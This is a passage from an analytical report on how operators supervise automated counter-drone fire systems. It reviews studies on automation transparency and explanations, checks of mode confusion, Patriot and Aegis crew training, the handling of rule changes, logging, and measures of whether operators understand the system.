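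In the most informative of the recent trials, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students made 200 choices each, with up to 25 seconds per choice. The software's advice was right 75% of the time. With low transparency, the display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. With high transparency, it also showed bar graphs of the software's calculations, including which weather and terrain effects it had taken into account.

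With high transparency, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. The accuracy gain came from accepting good advice more often ("hits", in the terms of Chen and colleagues). The students rejected bad advice ("correct rejections") no more often than before, even though the graphs contained the mistakes, such as a missing rain symbol or a wrong number. They also became more inclined to agree in general.

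Half of the students were also told whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. This made no overall difference. When confidence was low, they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice. Showing a score such as 0.95 beside the word "hostile" may similarly lead operators to accept high scores and hesitate over lower ones, without getting any better at telling which labels are wrong.

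In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever participants' trust seemed inappropriate, software told them to take their time and check the display, but their accuracy did not improve. Two studies from 2025 suggest that the benefits of transparency depend on the design and the person. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* found that extra information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation, which favours a clear mark such as "will act" over a panel of raw test results. *The benefits of automation transparency* found that transparency improved accuracy only for people with good control of their attention.

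*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and increased workload. Transparency helped but did not undo the harm. An operator with five seconds is well outside the tested range and may benefit less.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that more transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it led people to check the automation less and stop taking extra time over high-risk missions. The paper presents the time saved as an advantage. This is doubtful for a weapon, because the operator is there largely to check carefully before a risky shot. In the same study, high-risk missions were associated with more checking and better rejection of wrong advice.

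#### Explanations from several drones at once

The search-drone study by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang is closer to supervised autonomy, because its drones acted without asking. After a trial with students, the researchers moved a short note about each event and the drone's response next to the drone on the map. A longer explanation with pictures appeared only if the drone's confidence was low. They then showed recordings of about 90 seconds to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience, paused the recordings, and asked what was happening.

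When two drones reacted at once, 64% of the workers understood both reactions with short explanations, and 48% did with long ones. On average only about 16 workers saw each recording, so the difference may come down to two or three people. The short explanations may have helped, but they did not make the task feel easier, as median workload scores were about the same at 86 for the short version and 84.5 for the long one.

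People rarely noticed when a drone was wrong. The workers grasped 23% of the situation correctly when a drone mistakenly reported a person, compared with 62.5% when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed the false report. With one event on the screen, more than 80% of the workers checked the video or said they wanted to, but with two events only about 20% looked at both videos.

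Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison. The false person may also have been hard to see. Ten of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising things in the video came from the recording that contained it.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's redesign has another weakness for a weapon. If long explanations appear only when the software's confidence is low, a confident mistake, such as labelling a survey drone hostile with a score of 0.95, gets the shortest explanation. They recommend prioritizing actions with serious consequences as well as uncertain ones. At an air base, that might mean showing a camera image for every automatic shot while friendly drones are flying, whatever the score. Their blinking icon for a drone that needed help worked better, because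 six of the seven experts noticed the problem and said they would take over. A blinking "CANNOT FIRE" beside drone C could work the same way.

#### A warning from Army pilots

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against explaining everything to operators. In the study, 24 US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, did four cockpit-like tasks at once. Automation could take over a task when a computer model calculated that the pilot was overloaded. Each aviator tried four versions, which differed in whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether the automation suggested a takeover or carried it out without asking.

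The fuller display increased pilots' workload, which Vogl and colleagues had expected it to reduce. Pilots with the sparse display also better understood the situation and what would happen next. When the automation asked for approval before acting, pilots kept better track of the situation as control changed hands and relied on the automation more appropriately. The best combination was a sparse display with automation that asked first, and the worst was a full display with automation that acted by itself. Adding detailed explanations to supervised autonomy produces roughly that worst combination.

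The comparison is limited because the pilots were sharing out routine tasks, and nobody could die if the automation took the wrong one. But their result differs sharply from that of the students, who felt less busy with more transparency. This is probably because the students had a single task, which the explanations were about, while the pilots had to read theirs on top of four other tasks. An operator facing six drones is more like the pilots. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving reasons only in certain phases or when the operator requests them.

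#### How far the results agree

The studies are less favourable to transparency than the better-known trials suggest. The 2024 study of students cites reviews in which transparency often made people use automation more accurately. But Rajabiyazdi, in a meta-analysis of ten studies, could not conclude that it improves performance on average. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared four ways of showing information to people supervising robots. The type of display affected how much they trusted the interface, but their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. Self-ratings are weak evidence of how well people did, but a display that raised only trust would not have done what Chen and colleagues wanted.

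Studies with experienced people have been somewhat more encouraging. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship navigators information from an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, at four levels of transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists their study among those of experts that have generally found better performance. However, navigators usually have longer to think than air defence operators.

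The best source on counter-drone operators is still Doroftei and colleagues. They report that when software changed a drone's classification and briefly showed which sensors had caused the change, operators judged more accurately how far to trust it. Small cards that expanded on request worked better than large pop-ups, which covered neighbouring tracks. They call the benefit of putting the evidence in one place "clear, measurable", but publish no measurements and no comparison group. Their advice is plausible, but it is based on watching many such systems in trials rather than on an experiment.

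### What explanations cost

Suppose an operator under pressure reads four words a second (an invented value). "Target engaged" takes half a second to read. "Fired at A without asking: 2.5 s left, limit 6 s" is 11 words, counting the numbers and units, and takes nearly three seconds. Reading six such messages would take 16.5 seconds, almost all of the 17.5 seconds available for decisions in the six-drone example. The reasons for past shots therefore belong in a log that the operator can read when no drones are approaching.

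People's memory is also limited. The workers in the search-drone study could correctly report about four details, however many events there were, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest limiting each explanation to four. Six drones with four details each would make 24 in total, and even a mark and a countdown for each drone would make 12, so the console has to select which drones to show in full.

Doroftei and colleagues recommend grouping low-priority tracks when the screen fills up and offering a "focus mode" for the most important one. Both features depend on how the software ranks drones. If it ranks them by whether they need a decision, A drops down the list because the system is dealing with it, and C drops too because the approve button has no effect, even though C is the drone most likely to hit the base. A better ranking would put first the drones that will get through unless someone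 acts.

Explanations can also persuade people to give up correct judgements. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested explanations from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. People agreed with the software 74% of the time without explanations, 86% with a dashboard of reasons, and 89% with a chat program that answered questions. Their score for correctly relying on the software rose from 0.35 to about 0.5, but their score for correctly relying on their own judgement fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat program. People rated the chat program slightly higher than the dashboard, although they were slightly less accurate with it. Operators' opinions of a display therefore don't reliably show whether it helps them catch mistakes.

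An explanation can also be believable without giving the real cause, which happens easily if programmers write the messages separately from the rule. Suppose headquarters raises the time limit from 6 to 12 seconds and nobody updates the text. The system fires at B with 12 seconds left, and the operator reads "less than 6 s left". Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the operator keeps expecting the old limit. To prevent this, the software can build each message from the recorded test results and the settings in force at that moment.

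The class test is harder to explain than the time, zone and inhibit tests. Those are explicit conditions, so the software can report exactly why each one passed or failed. A classifier trained on images does not contain a list of reasons. A message such as "hostile: four rotors, heading for base" may describe the drone accurately even if the score depended mostly on something else in the image, such as the background. The operator may then see the four rotors and feel reassured without good reason.

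Showing evidence is safer than showing a reason of that kind. Doroftei and colleagues want every high-priority alert to include the latest camera image, a short history of the track and any radio identification. But some workers in the search-drone study looked at the pictures in the explanation box instead of the live video. The software had selected those pictures to support its decision, so an operator who looks only at them may repeat its mistake. The live video should be one click away, and preferably already on the screen.

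### Simplifying the rule instead

If the system's behaviour takes too long to explain, designers can change the behaviour. The boundary is hard to show mainly because it depends on speed, and a fixed ring would remove that problem. The operator could learn it in one shift, and the map could show it permanently. The table gives the time left for a decision when a drone first comes within range of automatic fire, using the same invented values as before:

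| Rule | Drone at 14 m/s | Drone at 40 m/s | Drone at 60 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary depends on speed | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Fixed ring at 1,140 m | 45 s | 6 s | Too late to intercept |
| Fixed ring at 1,560 m | 75 s | 16.5 s | 6 s |

The smaller ring fails against fast drones. The interceptor has to launch while they are at least 1,200 metres away, outside the ring, so the system would never fire at them by itself. The larger ring works against all three, but the system would then fire at a slow drone even though a person had 75 seconds to decide. This simpler rule would exclude the operator in the cases where the operator could help most, because the base's own survey drones fly at 14 metres per second and 75 seconds is long enough to phone the survey team.

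Designers could compromise by using two rings, one at 930 metres for drones slower than 30 metres per second and one at 1,560 metres for faster ones. The operator would have 30 seconds for a drone flying at 14 metres per second, and the system could still stop one flying at 60. If a drone's estimated speed fluctuated around 30, the system would keep switching between the rings, so designers would need a margin like the one they use for confidence scores.

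Another simplification is to bar the system from firing automatically at any drone, such as B, once it has asked the operator for approval to engage that drone. "Will ask" would then always mean the same thing and need no countdown. The known drawback is that drones get through when the operator is too busy to answer. That may be acceptable at a base that expects single drones, but not at one that expects six at once.

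None of the trials described here compared a simpler rule with a better explanation of a complicated one. The cockpit research on mode logic supports simpler rules, since the parts pilots misunderstood were the more complex ones. So do the results of Vogl and colleagues, whose pilots did best when the automation asked first and explained little. An operator who already knows a simple rule also doesn't have to read a display in the 2.5 seconds available for drone A.

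But some conditions have to stay, however confusing they are. Removing the inhibit for friendly aircraft would make the system's behaviour easier to predict, but it would also let the system fire with a crewed helicopter in the sector. Designers have to explain that condition instead, and an operator can act on a message as short as "friendly aircraft in sector". The time test is a better candidate for simplification, because its changing boundary is hard to draw and it is easy to calculate how much worse a cruder version would perform.

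## Testing, training and changing the rules

Even a simple rule is confusing if the console doesn't show all of it. Designers can look for missing information before they build the console by comparing what the system will do with what the operator knows about it.

### Checking the design on paper

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews ways of proving mathematically whether a model of a system has a given property. In model checking, software searches every state the model can reach and, if a state violates the property, lists the sequence of events that led to it.

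Degani and Heymann applied this approach to mode confusion. The analyst models the machine's states and the events that move it between them, then builds a second, usually smaller, model of what the operator knows from the manual and the screen. Both models start in matching states and run through the same events, but the operator's model changes only when the operator can see the event. If the two models predict different behaviour, something is missing from either the interface or the manual.

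Suppose a small counter-drone system has two modes, manual and automatic, and one inhibit for friendly aircraft in the sector. The console displays the mode but not the inhibit. The manual states that the system asks in manual mode and fires in automatic. The machine has four states and the operator's model has two, which makes eight combinations. The table shows what happens in each when a hostile drone arrives that passes every other test:

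| Actual mode | Friendly aircraft in sector | What the system does | Operator believes "manual" | Operator believes "automatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Requests approval | Correct | Waits for a shot that needs approval |
| Manual | Yes | Nothing | Waits for a request | Waits for a shot |
| Automatic | No | Fires | Fires while the operator waits for a request | Correct |
| Automatic | Yes | Nothing | Waits for a request | Waits for a shot |

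If the operator sees every mode change, only four of the eight combinations can occur, and two of those are errors. One error occurs when the operator switches to automatic, a friendly aircraft enters the sector, and a hostile drone then arrives. The operator expects the system to fire, but it doesn't. If a supervisor can change the mode from another room while the operator relies on an order board, all eight combinations can occur and six are errors. In one of the six, the system fires when the operator thought it needed approval.

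The console must display the inhibit and keep the mode in view. Heymann and Degani proposed a procedure for finding the least an operator can safely know, which merges system states as long as no error results. The two states with a friendly aircraft present cannot be merged. The system does nothing in either, but when the aircraft leaves, it requests approval in one state and fires without it in the other. The mark "may not act" beside a drone does not show the operator which will happen.

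Similar checks have found real faults. Harrison modelled a medical infusion pump whose screen had three messages meant to show that it was delivering medicine. The check found that pressing a function key could replace the message while the pump was still running. The equivalent check on a counter-drone console would test whether "automatic fire on" appears exactly when automatic fire is on. Another study found that a telephone with call waiting would not put an emergency number on hold, although the caller had learned that any call could be held. That restriction works much like the hidden inhibit.

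### What a paper check misses

Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of states. Under the full seven-test rule, six drones share one mode but can differ on each of the other six tests, which gives 2 × 64⁶, or about 137 billion, combinations. Some methods can search large models without visiting each state separately, but range and speed add another difficulty because they vary continuously. Bolton and colleagues wrote that the techniques of the time could handle no more than about half a dozen continuous quantities, and six drones have twelve, a range and a speed for each. Designers can replace the numbers with categories such as "more than six seconds left", but they may then miss a fault that depends on the exact values.

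The weakest part of the check is its model of what the operator believes, because real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to record accurately. A check based on the manual finds only the errors that someone who had learned the manual perfectly would still make. Designers can add the rules that operators tend to infer, such as "it handles the close ones", and run the check again. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a method that revises the model of the person whenever a simulation produces a counterexample.

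Model checking also doesn't verify the class test's answer, so the classifier needs its own trials. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) examined a signal meant to warn when a drone detector was unsure. The signal did well overall, but mostly by flagging easy errors that already had low scores. Among confident detections, it ranked errors no better than the detector's ordinary score. An engineer testing the invented system should measure errors separately among tracks that score above 0.90, since the system fires only at those.

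Trials with crews are also necessary, but following a script can make them less useful. Hawley reports that in later tests of Patriot software, friendly-fire incidents occurred especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. If a crew knows that six hostile drones will arrive at ten o'clock, the test is poor evidence of whether they would stop a shot at a survey drone at half past nine.

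### What training has to add

The errors found on paper are a good basis for training. In a prediction drill, the instructor freezes a simulated scene and asks the operator whether the system will fire, ask for approval or hold fire, which condition decides this, and how long is left to stop it. The instructor then lets the scene run. Drones A, B and C would make a useful first set because they look so alike. Asking for the condition matters because an operator can correctly predict that the system will hold fire on C while wrongly believing that C is friendly.

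Training needs to include rare cases deliberately. Javaux modelled everything a pilot needs to know about an autopilot, then let the rarely used parts fade. The remaining knowledge led to mode confusion in unusual conditions. If 5% of engagements at a base are automatic, an operator needs 59 engagements to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one automatic engagement, while a simulator can show ten in an hour. Hawley also recommends training on "tough cases", though he warns that extreme situations are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

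Trainees may learn to reject shots they should allow if a course has too many exceptions, for example if half the drones in the drills are mislabelled friendly aircraft. Instructors could follow these drills with longer sessions in which exceptions are about as common as in real operations.

*Practice in vetoing* has to run at full speed on the console the operator will use. The system may fire at a drone flying at 50 metres per second three seconds after it passes 1,500 metres, and a review takes five seconds. The operator has to learn that there is no time for a review in this case, and that a rejection makes sense only if they already have a reason for it, such as knowing that a survey flight is running late. Drills should also include recalls after launch, buttons that don't work, and attacks in which the right decision is to do nothing.

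### How the Army retrained Patriot crews

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for its rote drills. According to Hawley, completing the drills had become the practical test of whether someone was ready to join a crew. The Army later added scenarios similar to the shootdowns and taught trainees how to query the system to check its classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong.

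Hawley is less satisfied with the rest. The courses did not become substantially longer, and most changes were additions to old curricula. Breaking Defense writes that the Army "reformed and increased" the training, though not enough for Hawley. The two accounts differ somewhat on how much was added.

In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley describes a demonstration of the training he wanted instead. His team and the Air Defense School built a course around deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult tasks with feedback from experts. Soldiers from a working Patriot unit tried it, and he reports positive results on every criterion. He gives no figures, and his own team helped judge the course. Afterwards units could buy the additional training equipment, but the Army largely kept its existing teaching method.

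Personnel practices also limited how much training could achieve. Reaching an ordinary working standard takes several years of full-time effort, and the Army often reassigned soldiers before then. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said that the latest Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. A counter-drone system that looks easier to use could have the same problem, because automation removes the routine work and leaves the operator with the difficult cases.

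The Army also changed how it used the machine. In a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal, *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley said that the Army was "backing away (albeit slowly)" from fully automatic operation. The Weapon Safe function was part of that change. The Army manual quoted by Brookings still describes automatic mode as typical against ballistic missiles, so the change was only partial.

### Patriot and Aegis: similar machines, different organisations

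Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify a threat and fire at it without human input, so the comparison is mostly about the people and rules around them:

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic functions | Modes for identification and engagement | Separate rules for identifying tracks, removing false ones, alerting the crew and firing |
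| Guidance | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 | Preference for decisions by sailors |
| Identification | Crews learned to trust the system's labels | Several qualified sailors work on a track, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills and fast reactions | Warnings that equipment may fail |

Separate switches for each function are useful because a crew can let the machine clear false tracks from the screen without also letting it fire. The crew then has less reason to accept automatic fire just to get help with false tracks. But separate switches also create more combinations of settings for the crew to remember.

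Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build a bias towards the machine or towards the human, and that neither prevents every accident. They cite the crew of USS Vincennes as trusting the machine too little. That reading is weaker than it looks, because the Navy training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the crew had learned. Sailors following the manual must also assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact gives no correct identification reply. That rule hardly teaches distrust of the equipment, since a friend with a broken transponder would become a target.

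The comparison also doesn't show whether the Navy's approach produces fewer mistakes, because the two systems work in different places against different traffic, and Kahn and colleagues do not give an error rate for each. It does support the narrower point that two units with the same counter-drone system can end up with operators who behave quite differently, because one unit's training rewards speed and the other's rewards checking.

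### One rule change, from headquarters to the night shift

Even good training goes out of date when the rule changes. Suppose that at ten o'clock on Tuesday, headquarters makes the change described earlier and raises the invented base's time limit from 6 to 12 seconds.

The day crew gets a briefing with a slide that reads "time limit now 12 s". This is accurate, but an operator could take it to mean twelve seconds to decide. A better briefing would go through every case in which the new software behaves differently from the old rule. The formal check lists these cases when it is run with the new software as the machine and the old rule as the operator's model. One of them is drone B, which the system now fires on three seconds after requesting approval instead of nine.

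The night crew learns of the change from a line in the handover notes. An operator returns from leave on Friday, and the outgoing operator says that automatic mode is on and the evening has been quiet. When drone B appears, the returning operator starts the usual five-second review. This was safe under the old rule, but the system now fires two seconds before the review ends.

Nobody in this chain has disobeyed an order. Even a briefing that reaches 18 of the base's 20 operators leaves a gap, because if two operators work each shift and the roster is random, about one shift in five will include someone who missed it. Several precautions could help:

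- Headquarters can announce a start time and keep the old limit until every crew has practised with the new one. The base then keeps the old limit for longer, even if a larger attack is expected.
- The console can show each operator the changes since their last shift and ask for a prediction about a sample drone before they take over.
- The handover can cover the current mode, the time limit, every active inhibit with the reason for it, failed sensors, and anything the system did that surprised the outgoing crew.
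- A supervisor can restrict the console to manual until the operator has practised with the new rule. At night, with nobody else available, this leaves the base without automatic defence.

Kahn and colleagues recommend requalifying users when a system changes. Requalifying them for every small update would take a lot of time, and operators might stop paying attention to it. A reasonable test is whether the update changes the answer to "will it fire?" for any drone. Under this test, a new time limit requires requalification even though a technician changes only one number, while a new map colour usually would not.

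The same applies to words, if Hawley's account of the Patriot "ready" order is right. A briefing on any new procedure should therefore cover familiar commands whose effect has changed.

### What current training and fast approval provide

Counter-drone training in the United States has grown quickly, but public descriptions of it contain little about automatic fire. EIN Presswire's *10th Mountain Division Expands Counter-sUAS Expertise Through Leader-Focused Academy* describes a four-day course in June 2026 that was meant to teach leaders how to organise training in their own units, not to make them expert operators. Major Tom McGinnis of the division said that the Army did not yet have standardised tactics, techniques or procedures for countering drones. Units that write their own will probably adapt faster, but a soldier who transfers may find that the same order means something else in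 the new unit.

The FBI's course for police who operate counter-drone systems covers detection at night, awareness of the surrounding airspace and coordinated countermeasures, followed by practical exercises, according to DVIDS's *JIATF-401 Strengthens Counter-UAS Partnership Through Training*. Prediction drills would fit naturally into those exercises. Soldiers at Fort Drum trained in May on an earlier version of the Bumblebee interceptor, which the War Department's *Bumblebee V1 System Sharpens 10th Mountain Division's Counter-Drone Edge* describes as tracking drones "with limited operator input". Trainees need to know exactly what input they must still give. Both sources are short official announcements, so the courses may well teach more than the announcements mention.

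According to sUAS News' *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-Drone Handbook* (2026), the task force's handbook sets out a common vocabulary. This could help if every unit used the same words for approval and veto. The War Department's *Joint Task Forces Train on Counter-UASs, Strengthen Homeland Defense* says success depends on troops having proper training and the necessary permissions.

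However, the task force has "one measure of effectiveness", the rapid delivery of counter-drone equipment, according to EIN Presswire's *Joint Task Force test advances drone defenses*. The September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone reviews also pushes for speed. Faster delivery protects a base sooner but leaves less time to find out what operators believe about the new equipment. Prediction drills can fit into that schedule, since an instructor needs only a recording and a list of questions.

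### What the log must hold

When a shot surprises someone, investigators need to reconstruct what the system did and what the operator could have known. Suppose that the returning operator on Friday tried to reject the shot at drone B. The table compares a minimal log with a fuller one:

| Time | Minimal log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Nothing | B at 1,500 m, 40 m/s, hostile 0.95. Time left 15 s, limit 12 s, set by HQ on Tuesday at 10:00. Screen: "Approve B?" |
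| 3 s | "Fired at B" | B at 1,380 m. Time test now passes, as do all others. System fires without approval |
| 5 s | Nothing | Operator presses REJECT, 2 s after launch |

Investigators could not tell from the minimal log whether the operator had agreed with the shot, left the room or tried to stop it. The fuller log shows that the operator answered in the usual five seconds and had last worked under a different limit.

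The log should record the result of every test, including "unknown", together with the thresholds, software version, sensor faults and mode at that moment. It should also include a copy of what the screen displayed and every button the operator pressed, even those that had no effect. All consoles and weapons should use the same clock, because if different machines logged the launch and the rejection, a three-second clock error would reverse their order.

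Logs also need entries for cases where the system did not fire. A log that starts only when the system fires would not include drone C, which got through because a friendly aircraft was in the sector. Recording every bird would produce a lot of useless data, so designers could keep full records only for tracks that the software labelled hostile or unknown, or that an operator selected.

A machine cannot log what the operator expected it to do, so someone has to ask, preferably before the operator sees the log, because people who know the outcome easily misremember what they thought beforehand. If the answer can lead to punishment, operators may say they expected what happened.

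### Measuring whether operators understand the system

Hawley's criticism of rote drills suggests measuring whether operators can predict what the system will do and stop it, rather than whether they completed a procedure. Each of three possible measures can mislead if a unit uses it carelessly.

The *share of correct predictions* comes from the drills. Suppose that out of 100 scenes the system asks in 90, fires in five and holds in five. An operator who always answers "it will ask" scores 90%, despite getting every unusual case wrong. Averaging the operator's scores for the three outcomes gives 33%. Small samples can also make operators look more accurate than they are, since someone who answers all 20 questions correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 14%.

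*Surprises per engagement* come from real shifts and exercises. After each engagement, and each time the system holds fire on a hostile drone, the operator reports whether the system did what they expected. Four surprises in 50 cases is a rate of 8%. A falling rate may mean that operators understand the system better, or that they have stopped forming expectations and accept whatever it does. Comparing the rate with the prediction scores would help to show which.

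Measuring *vetoes made in time* requires drills in which the instructor knows which drones are hostile. Suppose an operator faces ten real attackers and ten friendly drones that the software has labelled hostile. If the operator rejects nine of the friendly drones, eight of them before the window closes, the score is 80%. An operator who rejects everything immediately could score 100% and let all ten attackers through, so the unit must also count wrongful vetoes. It should also record the length of the window, because eight timely vetoes against drones flying at 14 metres per second are very weak evidence of what the operator can do at 50.
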